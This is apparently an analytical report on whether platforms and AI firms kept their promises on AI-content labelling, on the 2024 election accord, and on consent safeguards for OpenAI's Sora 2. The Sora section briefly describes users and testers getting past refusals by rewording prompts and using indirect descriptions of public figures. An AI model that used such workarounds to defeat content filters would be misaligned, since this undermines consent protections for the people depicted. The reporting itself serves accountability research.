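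Only 17% of videos that mixed AI clips with ordinary footage carried a disclosure, compared with 53% of fully AI-generated videos. Mixed videos can be more deceptive because the real footage makes the AI clips more believable.

An AI label can be lost when a video is copied from one platform to another. A YouTube channel that specialises in AI-generated explosions posted a short video of what looked like a nuclear blast and properly disclosed that it was AI-generated, with a label on the video and a note in the description. Somebody then copied the clip to TikTok without a label and presented it as real footage from Iran. TikTok either could not detect the clip's origin or did not act on it.

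Rijsbosch and colleagues took a larger sample at the end of August 2026. They used fresh accounts to search Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube for 15 words connected with public risks, such as "war", "migrants" and "police", and five connected with AI, such as "deepfake" and "madewithai", and collected 10,722 posts. AI labels, whether added by creators or platforms, appeared on 34% of the posts on Instagram, 21% on TikTok, 12% on YouTube and 5% on X. Among posts from the risk-related searches alone, the shares were 19%, 11%, 5% and 1%. Nobody knows how many of the 10,722 posts were AI-generated, so these shares depend as much on what people post on each platform as on how well it labels.

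To get a true rate, three of the researchers examined 500 of the posts by hand, taking 100 from the risk-related searches and 25 from the AI-related ones on each platform. They judged 177 to be wholly or partly generated or manipulated, and 75 of those to be deepfakes under the European Commission's July 2026 guidelines. The platforms had labeled 14 of the 43 deepfakes from the risk-related searches.

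Platforms labeled 33% of the 43 deepfakes, with a 95% range of roughly 20% to 47% by the Wilson interval, a method suited to small samples. This rules out that platforms label most such deepfakes, at least among posts like these, but the sample is too small to tell whether they label a quarter or nearly half. Rates for single platforms ran from 20% to 50%, but each rests on about 11 deepfakes, too few to rank the platforms.

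Where view counts were available, the deepfakes in the sample had a median of 160,000 views and an average of eight million. Some showed fabricated war scenes, and many others depicted politicians.

The main change since 2025 is that platforms now apply more of the labels themselves. In the full 2026 sample, creators had applied 37% of the labels on TikTok and 42% on Instagram, and the platforms had applied most of the rest. The samples differ too much to measure the shift exactly, but the June 2025 TikTok collection contained only one automatic label, and a change of hashtags could not plausibly account for the whole increase to a majority in 2026.

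### The platforms' explanations

Platforms have said little in public about these results. After the first Indicator audit, Meta, Pinterest and TikTok spoke only on background. They did not dispute the findings and said labelling was a work in progress. Google and LinkedIn did not reply. Claire Leibowicz of Partnership on AI told Indicator that companies should name any real technical obstacles so that others can help, and should not use complexity as an excuse for inaction.

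Rijsbosch and colleagues accept that reliable detection is very hard when signals are missing. Missing signals probably explain many of the unlabelled deepfakes in their sample, but far fewer of the missing labels in the upload tests. In September, the four platforms labelled 28 of the 38 uploads that carried verifiable Content Credentials. They failed to label the other ten, even though a free website could read the credentials.

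Platforms also worry about labelling real photographs as AI-generated. In 2024, Meta's label appeared on genuine pictures that photographers had adjusted with an AI feature in Lightroom or Photoshop. PetaPixel's *Instagram is Changing How It Labels AI Content, Again* (2024) reported that Meta announced in September it would change the label to "better reflect the extent of AI used in content". For pictures that AI had only edited, it moved the notice into the post's menu. The photographers' complaint was fair, and an unjustified label can harm a photographer's reputation. But few people open the menu, so viewers may not learn that a picture was edited, even when the edit changes what it shows.

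YouTube's policy lets creators remove labels that its internal detection system applied. Viewers see the label at first, but a dishonest creator can take it off.

Another defence is that platforms remove or demote harmful deepfakes, so counting labels misses part of what they do. Instagram's reports to the EU's moderation database offer some support for this. Between January 2025 and September 2026, about 9% of its statements concerned content tagged as synthetic media, and 99.97% of those described removal or reduced visibility. But the database has no filter for labelling decisions, so it cannot be used to tell whether Instagram removes posts instead of labelling them or does both.

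Rijsbosch and colleagues rechecked their 75 deepfakes two to four weeks after collecting them. Four were gone, one from Instagram and three from TikTok, and two of these had been labelled. X had age-restricted four others, all sexual. Removal had therefore done little about the unlabelled deepfakes that people were still finding through search, although the sample could not include any that platforms had deleted before it was collected.

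### The Oversight Board and Meta's December 2026 rule

The most detailed account of how labelling works inside one company comes from the Oversight Board, which can question Meta about individual posts. Its case on the June 2025 Israel-Iran war concerned a Facebook video that appeared to show widespread destruction in Haifa, Israel. The post had more than 700,000 views, several commenters pointed out that it was AI-generated, and six users reported it. Nobody at Meta reviewed it, and when the Board took up the case, Meta said the post needed no label.

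The Oversight Board's *Board Calls for New Rules on Deceptive AI During Conflicts* said Meta should have applied its stronger "High Risk AI" label, which is meant for content that could deceive people on important matters. At that time, a video got the ordinary "AI info" label only if the person posting it disclosed the AI or if someone escalated the post to Meta's policy staff, which happened infrequently. Meta's promise to detect AI content had thus covered images much better than video. By September 2026 Instagram was automatically labelling six of the eight test videos, so the Board's account of video labelling was already out of date for Instagram.

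Another case shows how high Meta's bar for adding a label after review can be. An eight-second video appeared to show the Hungarian politician Péter Magyar raging about automated campaign calls. Meta's *AI-Generated Video of Hungarian Politician* (2026) explains that the video did not merit a label because it seemed intended as comedy, and so was unlikely to create a "particularly high risk of materially deceiving the public". That test is much narrower than Clegg's, under which people ought to know when photorealistic content came from AI, and which can therefore cover jokes.

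On 17 September 2026 the Oversight Board ruled on two more deepfakes. One showed a Labour councillor in Scotland appearing to say that refugees were welcome "even if they rape our women". The councillor and another user reported it, but no human at Meta reviewed either report. Meta later concluded that the video broke no rule and needed no label. The majority in *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* (2026) ordered Meta to remove it as hate speech against refugees. They said that if it had not been hate speech, Meta should have left it up with a "High Risk AI" label.

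One minority of the Board thought the "High Risk" label too restrictive for political speech and preferred the ordinary label. Another favoured removal, partly because it believed Meta applies few AI labels in practice. If so, a rule that relies on labels instead of removal offers limited protection.

The second video altered a news interview with a young Muslim campaigner for women's health to show her giving absurd fitness advice while eating junk food. Meta had left it up because its rule on "unwanted manipulated imagery" does not cover a false account of someone's conduct, according to Meta's *AI-Generated Video of Female Campaigner* (2026). The Board ordered its removal too. It called Meta's rules for AI deepfakes "consistently and fundamentally inadequate", a phrase quoted in the headline of Bell (2026), *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes*. The two decisions made nine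 recommendations, according to Constantin (2026), *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate*. Among other things, the Board wanted wider use of the "High Risk" label, heavier penalties for accounts that repeatedly share deceptive deepfakes, and more data on when Meta applies labels. Meta agreed to take down both videos and said it would review the recommendations.

On 2 December 2026, Meta began requiring Facebook and Instagram users to label realistic AI-generated images, which were previously exempt, as well as video and audio (EconoTimes, *Meta Cuts Recommendation Reach for Unlabeled Realistic AI Content*, 2026). When Meta detects a post without a required label, it stops recommending the post and notifies the creator, who can add the label or ask for a review. Accounts that repeatedly break the rule lose all recommendations to new audiences. Cartoonish content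 and lightly edited images are exempt (Harrison Dupré, *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*, 2026).

This reverses creators' incentive to leave AI posts unlabelled. Some studies have found that people engage less with posts labelled as AI, so creators who disclosed their use of AI could lose reach to those who didn't. In May, Instagram introduced an optional "AI creator" label for accounts and said that using it would not affect distribution. It later told accounts built around an AI-generated persona to adopt a new "AI-generated profile" label or lose recommendations, according to MediaPost's *Instagram Limits Reach For Creator Profiles Without 'AI-Generated' Label*. The December rule extends that approach to individual posts.

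Meta can still only enforce the rule against posts it detects. In the passage that Harrison Dupré quotes, Meta also describes limiting the post and telling its creator, but doesn't say that it will add the label itself, so the account's existing followers might still see an unlabelled deepfake. Hutchinson (2026), in *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*, quotes Meta's admission that "our systems may not always get this right". A photographer whom Meta wrongly flags now loses audience, a heavier penalty than the misplaced labels of 2024. Harrison Dupré doubts that Meta will enforce the rule effectively, given how much harmful AI video it has left online, and no audit has tested the rule yet.

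### What the Digital Services Act expects

The 2024 promises were voluntary, though European law already encouraged similar measures. The EU's Digital Services Act places its heaviest duties on platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, including Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. Since August 2023, these platforms have had to identify the serious risks their services create, for example to elections, public security or fundamental rights, and take reasonable, proportionate and effective steps to reduce them.

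Article 35 of the EU's Digital Services Act lists possible steps, including giving realistic fake images, audio and video "prominent markings" and offering users an easy way to flag such content themselves. Choosing other measures is not in itself a breach, and the act does not specify what a label should look like, which detection methods to use or how to deal with mistakes. Commission guidelines set a firmer expectation for elections. Instagram, TikTok and YouTube have also signed the EU's Code of Conduct on Disinformation, which commits them to detect manipulative uses of AI proactively and warn users about them. Article 50 of the AI Act does not cover platforms that only host AI-generated content.

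Another part of the act gives the promises some legal force by requiring platforms to enforce their terms and conditions, including any rule that users must label AI-generated posts. A company that adopts such a rule and then ignores it could therefore be in more trouble than one that, like X, has no such rule.

The AI Act covers slightly different content from the platforms' rules. Its wording includes content generated or manipulated by any technique, so a convincing fake made in Photoshop or from video-game footage counts. The Commission's July 2026 guidelines on the act treat a fake as a deepfake if its subject could plausibly exist, even if no such person or event ever did. They exclude minor corrections such as cropping and colour adjustment. Rijsbosch and colleagues used these guidelines to decide what platforms ought to label, but did not conclude that any platform had broken the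 law, because they could not see everything the platforms do and regulators have not settled what the act requires.

### Verdict

Meta, TikTok and YouTube have partly kept their promises. All three now label AI-generated posts automatically and in large numbers. The auditors' results weaken the claim that these companies' voluntary commitments "cannot be taken seriously", which David Evan Harris, who helped write California's AI Transparency Act, made to Indicator in March. But in the September 2026 test, TikTok and YouTube missed files with intact Content Credentials, which both companies say they read. About two thirds of the deepfakes that the researchers found in risk-related searches had no label.

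Instagram's promise comes closest to "kept only after exposure". Its poor result in March became public, the Oversight Board told Meta to use Content Credentials at scale, and by September Instagram was labelling every test file that carried them. This sequence is consistent with exposure prompting the change, but Meta has not said why it changed, and the September result comes from 17 uploads. Instagram's record on real posts is still too weak to rate the promise higher than "partly kept".

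LinkedIn and Pinterest are also rated "partly kept", but on older evidence. Nobody has published a test of either since March 2026, when each missed posts from one of the three generators because of a problem its engineers could have fixed. X made no comparable promise in 2024, so its low score in the September test is not a broken commitment of that kind.

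## The 2024 accord on deceptive AI content in elections

X made no general promise in 2024 to label AI posts, but it joined a narrower accord on elections, as did Google, LinkedIn, Meta and TikTok. Twenty technology companies announced the accord on 16 February 2024 at the Munich Security Conference, and seven more signed later. The 27 signatories also included AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Stability AI and the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs, but not Midjourney. The Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024) gives the full text.

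The signatories defined deceptive AI election content as convincing AI-generated audio, video or images that fake how a candidate, election official or other key figure looks, sounds or behaves, or that give false information about when, where or how to vote. The accord did not cover text, nor did it cover models meant for research or mainly for business customers. It usually would not have covered a realistic AI picture of an invented crowd of migrants either, however misleading.

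| Commitment | What the signatories undertook to do |
|---|---|
| 1. Technology | Support work on provenance and detection, and work "toward" attaching machine-readable marks to realistic AI output |
| 2. Models | Assess their models for the risk of deceptive election content |
| 3. Detection | Seek to detect such content on their own platforms |
| 4. Response | Seek to deal appropriately with what they detect |
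| 5. Cooperation | Share best practices and explore ways to share tools and signals |
| 6. Transparency | Tell the public how they handle such content, for instance by publishing policies |
| 7. Outside experts | Keep engaging with civil society groups and academics |
| 8. Public awareness | Support efforts such as education campaigns |

The accord's wording is looser than most summaries suggest. A platform that looked for election deepfakes and found none would have kept the third and fourth commitments. The accord lists labelling only as something a response "may include", so a platform could leave a detected deepfake unlabelled and still argue that it had dealt with the post appropriately.

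The companies set no targets or reporting schedule and gave no outsider the right to audit them. They listed joint evaluation among the accord's seven goals, but none of the eight commitments required them to do it. The commitments applied only "through 2024."

### What the companies reported

The fullest review is *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University. It draws on three opportunities signatories had to report progress: a May 2024 letter from Mark Warner, then chair of the US Senate Intelligence Committee; updates published on the accord's website that September; and a December request from the Brennan Center to all 27 signatories for anything they wanted to add.

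It found that 85% of companies answered Senator Mark Warner, fewer than half sent an update to the website, and 12 of 27 answered the Brennan Center. The 85% is probably 22 of 26 companies. *Chairman Warner Shares Responses from AI Companies* (2024), a release from Warner's office, lists 20 replies and four companies that sent none: Gen, Inflection, NetApp and Nota. Microsoft also answered for its subsidiaries GitHub and LinkedIn, which brings the replies to 22. Warner's office never contacted the advertising technology firm Zefr, which leaves 26 companies.

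Companies addressed an average of 66.4% of the eight commitments, and an average of 75% in their letters to Warner. The 66.4% must exclude companies that stayed silent, because counting them as zero would bring the average below 60%.

The Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) rated each commitment as met, partly met, or not met, based on the company's report. A "met" rating required specific actions that covered most of the accord's examples, and reviewers were stricter where the accord's wording was firmer. They assumed good faith, accepting every claim as true without checking it against outside evidence. Of the "not met" ratings, 65.5% went to companies that had sent no report on the occasion being rated.

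The reviewers then kept each company's best rating from the three occasions, which favours companies that reported more often. The table shows the combined ratings for eight signatories, taken from the Brennan Center's *AI Elections Accord Evaluations* (2025).

| Company | Reports sent, out of 3 | Met | Partly met | Not met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 3 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| TikTok | 3 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
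| ElevenLabs | 3 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Amazon | 2 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Adobe | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Anthropic | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Stability AI | 2 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| X | 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 |

Google's ten-page letter to Warner, from vice president Mark Isakowitz (2024), names products and rules that an outsider could look up. Google was adding SynthID to images from its consumer services and to video from its Veo model, and it required election advertisers to disclose realistic synthetic content. Since March, YouTube had required creators to disclose realistic AI-altered material and showed a more prominent label on videos about elections and other sensitive topics. Google had also given €25 million to the European Media & Information Fund, which had paid for 70 projects in 24 countries. The Brennan Center's brief names the wrong fund. These figures measure outreach, so they cannot be used to estimate how many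 election deepfakes YouTube missed.

X's letter, from its head of US government affairs, Wifredo Fernández (2024), is mostly about Community Notes. It reports that about 3,500 notes on images and videos had appeared on more than 331,000 posts. It also says that X was "working on" a way for users to label their own AI content and "exploring" ways to detect such content. Nineteen months later, the UK parliamentary briefing mentioned earlier found no AI-labelling measure at X apart from Community Notes. The Brennan Center rated only X's fourth commitment, on responding to deceptive content, as met, and its evidence was X's written rules.

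TikTok told the Brennan Center that, of the videos it removed under its integrity rules in the third quarter of 2024, it had found over 97% before anyone reported them. That figure covers only the videos TikTok caught and includes every kind of breach of those rules, so it doesn't show how many AI fakes stayed up.

Warner's assessment was less favorable than the scores. He praised the companies' policies but saw "a very concerning lack of specificity and resourcing" in their enforcement. He said that few companies gave victims of impersonation a clear way to report it and that, less than 100 days before the US election, the industry had no robust, standard way to share information about harmful content. Sharing such information was closely related to the main aim of the fifth commitment.

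### What auditors found in European campaigns

AI Forensics, the group behind the 2025 TikTok study, examined what 38 French parties and coalitions posted between 1 May and 28 June 2024 (Romano, Schueler and colleagues, 2024, *Artificial Elections*). That period included the European Parliament election and most of the campaign for the snap legislative election. The study covered the parties' websites and their official accounts on Facebook, Instagram, X, TikTok, YouTube and LinkedIn.

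Three investigators judged suspicious images independently. They counted an image only if two detection toolkits and a reverse image search also confirmed that it was AI-generated. One toolkit came from TrueMedia, a signatory of the accord. They found 51 posts with AI-generated imagery on Facebook, Instagram and X, and neither the parties nor the platforms had labelled any of them.

The result of zero out of 51 comes from a narrow sample. The posts contained only 25 different images, and one far-right party, Reconquête, published 33 of the posts. The strict test for inclusion probably excluded some AI images, and, as Euronews (2024) noted, the study did not cover candidates' personal accounts or posts by supporters. Romano told Euronews that the study was "just the tip of the iceberg". The platforms had a partial excuse, since Meta had only begun using its new AI labels that May.

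Romano and colleagues accuse the parties and platforms of "critical negligence" for not honouring their commitments to label AI images. The charge against the parties rests on a separate EU code of conduct for the European Parliament election, which required signatories to clearly label any AI-generated content they used. But Europe-wide party alliances signed that code, not the French national parties in the study, so it bound them indirectly at most. The accord is also a weak basis for the charge against the platforms. Some images depicted President Macron and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, and could have met its definition of deceptive content, but others conveyed messages about immigration or crime without faking any public figure and probably did not.

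Later checks found that most AI campaign material still had no label. AI Forensics' *Artificial Elections 2.0* (2026) covered the official accounts of parties competing in the French municipal elections, from 14 January to 14 March 2026. Most of their AI-generated content had no label, even where the file carried a watermark such as SynthID. In the Netherlands, a consortium that includes AI Forensics tracked the municipal campaign in 30 municipalities on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X. In the first ten days, the researchers flagged 192 posts with AI visuals, about 90% of which had no label or disclosure (University of Amsterdam, *New CampAIgn Tracker reveals 90% of AI election content has no label*, 2026).

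The drop from 100% to 90% is not evidence of improvement, because the studies counted different things. The 2024 study looked for hyperrealistic images, while both 2026 studies also counted cartoons or graphics, which most platforms do not ask users to label. The Dutch sample also drew heavily on one party, the far-right PVV, whose candidates posted 37 of the 46 AI items in the town of Lelystad. The unlabelled SynthID files are stronger evidence of a labelling failure, because they carried a detectable signal. Detecting it requires Google's decoder, so Google has less excuse than Meta or X. The accord had lapsed by 2026, so the missing labels found that year did not breach it.

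Paid advertising was a stricter test of the platforms, because they can review an advertisement before it runs. Meta had already stopped accepting political advertising in Hungary by October 2025, according to the research institute Political Capital (2026). Yet Alliance4Europe's *The Enforcement Gap* (2026) describes a Facebook page called Kutyakalandok that ran five AI-generated videos in 121 political advertisements between 20 February and 10 April 2026. Meta classified all 121 as political and took some down, but the page's operators republished identical videos under new advertisement numbers, on the same day in 96% of observed cases. Meta still had the best removal record of the three platforms in the study, with an average response time of under a day. It evidently recognised the videos but did not stop the same page from uploading them again.

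There is less evidence on the generators. In a 2024 test reported by the newspaper Dawn, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, got image tools from OpenAI, Microsoft and others to make pictures such as President Biden in a hospital bed and election workers smashing voting machines, although all the companies had policies against misleading images. Midjourney, which had not signed the accord, did worst, producing misleading images in 65% of tests. The test came early in the accord's term, so it is better evidence of where the signatories started than of what they did afterwards.

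### The defence that no election changed

Defenders of the companies can point out that the large number of decisive deepfakes people feared never appeared. The UK's Alan Turing Institute found 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes in the 2024 British general election and 11 in the European and French elections combined, according to the IET's *Researchers find no evidence that AI-generated content impacted recent European elections*. The Brennan Center accepts that there is no direct evidence that AI disinformation changed the outcome of a major election that year. The nearest thing to a counterexample is Romania, whose Constitutional Court cited the extensive use of AI when it annulled the 2024 presidential election, according to Just Security's *The Munich Security Conference Provides an Opportunity*. The court was responding to evidence of Russian interference more broadly,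 so its ruling does not establish that AI content changed the result.

The Brennan Center responds that AI is eroding trust in information in ways that election results do not show. That may be right, but the accord was a promise about conduct, and the amount of harm does not show whether the companies kept it. A quiet year could have resulted from the companies keeping every commitment, but it could equally have resulted from propagandists finding older methods cheaper or voters ignoring what they saw. Judging the accord by results would also be unfair to the companies in a bad year, since a deepfake made with a non-signatory's tool could do great damage even if every signatory kept its word.

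Whether AI-generated content affected an election and whether companies kept their commitments are separate questions. Hungary's governing party, Fidesz, used AI-generated content extensively in its 2026 campaign and lost, with 36% of the vote, but its defeat does not make Meta's handling of the 121 advertisements any better. The robocalls that imitated President Biden's voice before the New Hampshire primary often feature in accounts of AI's harm in 2024, but they did not breach the accord because they went out in January, a few weeks before anyone signed it.

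### After the accord ended

At the next Munich Security Conference, in February 2025, the organisers held a roundtable on the accord and the future of AI in elections with 25 people from technology companies, government, universities and civil society. The conference's account of the discussion does not mention a renewal. Just Security had urged the companies to replace the one-year accord with a permanent one covering staffing, testing, researchers' access to data and detailed disclosure.

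On 16 March 2026, ahead of the US midterm elections, Warner (2026) wrote to technology companies again, including some that had never signed the accord, such as Bluesky and Canva. His requests were much more specific than the accord's commitments. He asked generator makers to add prominent visible watermarks, to require the same of companies that resell their tools, and to open rapid-response channels for journalists to check suspect media. He asked platforms to screen uploads for provenance signals and to keep a public database of synthetic media that broke their rules. He invited each company to commit to these measures publicly.

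As of June, he had got only a set of separate statements, which Bernard (2026) compared in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*. OpenAI described its existing marks and checking tool and said it would take no political advertising. Google pointed to SynthID and its rules against deceptive advertising. Anthropic, whose models make no images, audio or video, concentrated on misuse and political bias. Meta said it would label AI in advertisements and use Content Credentials to identify AI in ordinary posts. Bernard found no updated plan from Microsoft and no clear election policy at xAI. A week later, in Verified Voting's *A Call to Tech Companies* (2026), civil society groups were still appealing to technology executives to act.

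These plans are in some ways firmer than the accord, because when a company describes a particular tool, others can check whether it exists. But each company chose its own subjects, and there is no shared list to show what a company left out. In Europe, the AI Act has required disclosure of deepfakes since August 2026. In March, Warner described the American position as a patchwork of state laws and voluntary efforts.

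### Verdict

Most of the accord's commitments cannot be checked. Words such as "seeking", "supporting" and "working toward" could describe almost any level of effort, and only the company holds the evidence of how hard it looked for election deepfakes. The French audit found that the platforms had labelled none of the AI images it identified, but they had never firmly promised to label them.

The transparency commitment is the exception, and the signatories partly kept it. Six companies (ElevenLabs, Google, LG AI Research, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok) reported on all three occasions. Gen and Inflection did not report until the Brennan Center wrote to them in December 2024, when almost all of that year's elections were over. The accord itself ended on the date the companies had set rather than being abandoned, and several of them continued the provenance work afterward.

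## OpenAI's promise that Sora would show real people only with their consent

The election accord was hard to break because the companies had mostly promised to try. In September 2025 OpenAI, one of its signatories, promised that living people would appear in videos from its new model, Sora 2, only if they had opted in, so a single video could break the promise. Sora 2 generated video with speech and sound from a written description. OpenAI released it on 30 September in an iPhone app where users posted their clips to a shared feed. Access was by invitation and at first only in the United States and Canada. Early users were able to generate the actor Bryan Cranston, who had not opted in.

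### How the opt-in worked

People opted in by making a "cameo", a feature OpenAI later renamed "characters". According to OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here*, a user made one short recording of their face and voice to verify their identity and capture their likeness. The user then chose who else could put that likeness into a video: nobody, friends, or anyone on Sora (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Users could withdraw permission at any time, and could see and delete every video that contained their cameo, including other people's unposted drafts.

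Some people gave very broad consent. The boxer and influencer Jake Paul let the public use his face, and his cameo drew more than a billion views in six days, according to Rosenberg's University of Miami law review comment, *Forgiveness Before Permission*. Paul later announced that he was an investor in OpenAI.

A cameo governed only the likeness of the person who had made it, so OpenAI had to protect everyone else by refusing requests. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), the safety document for the model, listed "blocking generations that include real people" among the launch safeguards, with an exception for users who had consented through a cameo. In *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025), published the same day for a general audience, the company wrote only that it would "take measures to block depictions of public figures", a promise it could keep even if the measures failed. The system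 card is the better standard for judging OpenAI, because the company later said that opt-in had been its policy from the start.

OpenAI first used classifiers to screen the written prompt and any uploaded image. If the request passed, a second set of checks covered frames of the finished video, a description of the scene and a transcript of the sound, and could block the video. OpenAI also restricted uploads of photographs showing people and did not accept video uploads. The design was weakest on voices, because a transcript records the words but not who seems to be speaking them, and OpenAI did not explain how its checks would catch a good imitation of an actor.

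OpenAI published some results from tests that used thousands of prompts written to get past the safeguards. The filters caught 98.4% of forbidden sexual content that used someone's likeness and let through 97.6% of the acceptable material in that category. They caught 95.1% of forbidden violence and gore. None of the six categories it reported covered otherwise harmless videos of people who had not agreed to appear, which was the kind of failure that embarrassed OpenAI three weeks later.

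### Different rules for the living, the dead and fictional characters

| Who or what appeared | Rule at launch | Later changes |
|---|---|---|
| Living public figures | Refused unless they had made a cameo | Same rule, with "strengthened guardrails" from October 2025 |
| Other living people | Refused unless they had made a cameo | By March 2026, users could upload photographs of them after attesting to their consent |
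| Dead public figures | Allowed | From October 2025, estates could ask OpenAI to stop |
| Copyrighted characters | Allowed unless the owner opted out | From October 2025, more control for owners; in December, a licence from Disney |

Rosenberg describes a flood of videos of historical figures, above all Martin Luther King Jr., which the rule on the dead allowed. King's estate complained, and in mid-October it issued a joint statement with OpenAI. MacRumors' *OpenAI Strengthens Sora Protections Following Celebrity Deepfake Concerns* (2025) reported that the company cited "strong free speech interests" in depicting historical figures but agreed that estates and authorised representatives could ask it not to use a person's likeness. Fortune (2025) pointed out that OpenAI had not made clear who would count as a historical figure.

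There is a reasonable case for treating the dead differently, because they cannot record a cameo. A strict opt-in would have amounted to a ban, even on respectful or educational films. But OpenAI could have required an estate's permission in advance. It chose to let users go ahead until an estate objected, which, as Rosenberg argues, leaves families to search for the videos after other people have already seen them. In the same joint statement, the company accepted that public figures and their families should have the final say over the use of their likeness, but an opt-out gives them much less control than that.

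OpenAI was even more permissive with fictional characters. It told studios about the opt-out policy only a week before the release, according to Newcomer's *Hollywood Sees OpenAI Turning its Back on the Movies*. In early October its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised rights holders more control and a possible share of revenue. By 7 October the interface other companies used to access Sora 2 was rejecting both copyrighted characters and real people, according to *Sora 2 Now Live* (2025), a notice from Flora, which offered the model in its own product.

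*Bryan Cranston and SAG-AFTRA say OpenAI is taking their deepfake concerns seriously* describes a clip that showed Cranston taking a selfie with Michael Jackson. Under OpenAI's rules, the user needed consent to depict Cranston but not Jackson, who died in 2009.

### The complaints and the joint statement

The Inquirer reported that some users got around the limits on public figures within hours of the launch. OpenAI's first response helped only people who had already opted in by making a cameo. Bill Peebles, who led the Sora team, announced new settings that let users, for example, keep their cameo out of political videos or ban particular words. The Decoder's *OpenAI brings more control to Sora* linked the change to criticism of abusive deepfakes on the app.

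Cranston took the matter to SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union. On 20 October he, the union, OpenAI, the talent agencies CAA and UTA, and the Association of Talent Agents published a joint statement, which Geek Therapy's *SAG-AFTRA, OpenAI, Bryan Cranston Collaborate to Ensure Voice and Likeness Protections* (2025) reproduces in full. The parties agreed that Sora had generated Cranston's voice and likeness "in some outputs without consent or compensation". OpenAI expressed regret for what it called unintentional generations and said it had strengthened its guardrails for people who had not opted in. It also promised to answer complaints "expeditiously". The parties endorsed the NO FAKES Act, a proposed federal law on digital replicas.

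In a rare written admission, OpenAI confirmed that Sora had done what the company had promised to prevent. How often the safeguard failed remains unknown, because the admission refers only to "some outputs". The parties did not say what OpenAI had changed, and they did not set a target or appoint anyone to check. Sean Astin, the union's president, called the outcome a "positive resolution" and added that the policy "must be durable".

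### What outsiders tested

The best-known test of Sora 2 came from NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims in the news. On 14 October 2025, two of its analysts asked Sora for videos of 20 false claims that had recently spread online, rewording each request up to twice if Sora refused. Rubinson and Chomnalez (2025) report in *OpenAI's Sora* that it produced videos for 16 of the claims (80%), 11 of them at the first attempt.

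That figure has little to do with consent. The analysts left out six claims that centred on named public officials because OpenAI said it blocked public figures. The videos mostly showed invented people, such as a news anchor or a company spokesperson, and showing an invented person requires nobody's permission. A tool could therefore produce all 20 and still keep the consent promise.

Rubinson and Chomnalez made a few side checks on real people. Sora refused requests that named President Zelensky of Ukraine, but on 10 October an indirect description of him produced videos of a man who resembled him. The same approach failed from several accounts on 15 and 16 October, and Sora also refused indirect requests for Donald Trump and Elon Musk. OpenAI may have been tightening its filters before the joint statement, but a single request that worked one day and failed five days later could also reflect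 ordinary variation in what the filters catch.

No one appears to have published a systematic test of the strengthened guardrails. Other checks, some from before the joint statement and some from after it, tested other things. RMIT's *The Repost #07* (2025) summarises a civil rights group's work on hateful content and a Guardian report from the first days after the launch, in which researchers obtained videos of bomb scares and mass shootings. A later NewsGuard study tested whether chatbots could recognise Sora videos as AI-generated, and they mostly could not.

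Such a test would have been simple to design. An auditor could have listed performers who had not opted in, requested each of them by name and by description, and repeated the requests over several weeks. But the test would have needed many attempts, because twenty refusals in a row would still be compatible with a failure rate of about 14%. Showing that the rate is probably below 1% takes roughly 300 refusals in a row, far more than the side checks on three politicians and businessmen could provide.

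The remaining evidence is indirect. Cranston thanked OpenAI for improving its guardrails, which he probably would not have done if the clips had kept coming. Fortune (2025) wrote in mid-November that the company had clamped down on deepfakes of actors such as him. Neither is evidence of how the app treated less famous performers whose unions had not contacted OpenAI.

### Why OpenAI acted within three weeks

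OpenAI has not explained why it acted so quickly, but conceding was easy. Cranston wanted a policy that OpenAI already had, so the company could agree without withdrawing a feature or admitting that its rule was wrong. It also had no need to investigate, since the clips were public and Cranston could say whether he had consented.

The people complaining had unusual leverage. CAA and UTA represent many of the performers a film company would want to hire, and both had already publicly criticized Sora. UTA called the use of intellectual property without consent or payment "exploitation, not innovation" (Michigan Public, 2025). California had passed a law on performers' digital replicas the year before, and major studios were already suing Midjourney over copyright.

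OpenAI also wanted Hollywood's business. In December 2025, less than two months after the joint statement, Disney agreed to license more than 200 characters for Sora over three years and to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. The copyright scholar Matthew Sag told Fortune (2025) that AI companies must either filter aggressively or make deals with rights holders, and that licensing suits both sides better. Disney probably would not have signed if the actors' union had been campaigning against Sora, but there is no direct evidence that the talks influenced OpenAI's response to Cranston.

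Critics took the same speed as a sign that OpenAI had released Sora too early. Altman had told users in early October to expect "a very high rate of change" and some missteps, which he said OpenAI would fix quickly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI announces sweeping new copyright rule for Sora 2*. In a November letter, the consumer group Public Citizen asked OpenAI to withdraw Sora 2. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had cracked down on videos of public figures "only after an outcry" from estates and the union.

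A policy of fixing mistakes quickly works less well for a person's face than for software that crashes, because deleting a clip from the app does not remove copies people have already downloaded. It also favours people the company has reason to listen to. OpenAI promised to answer complaints from anybody, but published no figures on how many it received or how long it took to answer them.

### The March 2026 change

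OpenAI later loosened the rule for people who were not famous. In *Creating with Sora safely* (23 March 2026), it said users could now upload photographs of family and friends and turn them into videos "after attesting that they have consent from people featured". It applied stricter filters to these videos than to cameos, and even stricter filters to pictures of children. It also added a watermark whenever a user shared the result.

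Allowing uploaded photographs of real people was a considerable retreat from the system card, which had allowed real people only through a cameo. The person shown in a cameo recorded it and controlled its use, but for photographs OpenAI relied on the uploader's word and mentioned no way for the person pictured to find out. Private individuals had the most to lose. The training data presumably included too little of them for the model to depict them from a written description, so the upload limits had been their main protection.

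OpenAI's October statement gave all individuals "the right to determine how and whether they can be simulated". A tick-box completed by somebody else does not secure that right, even though OpenAI could fairly argue that consent was still compulsory and that most people who animate a family photograph mean no harm.

### Closing the product

On 24 March, the day after the date on that page, OpenAI announced that it would close Sora. The web and app versions ended on 26 April 2026, and outside developers were due to lose access on 24 September, according to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*.

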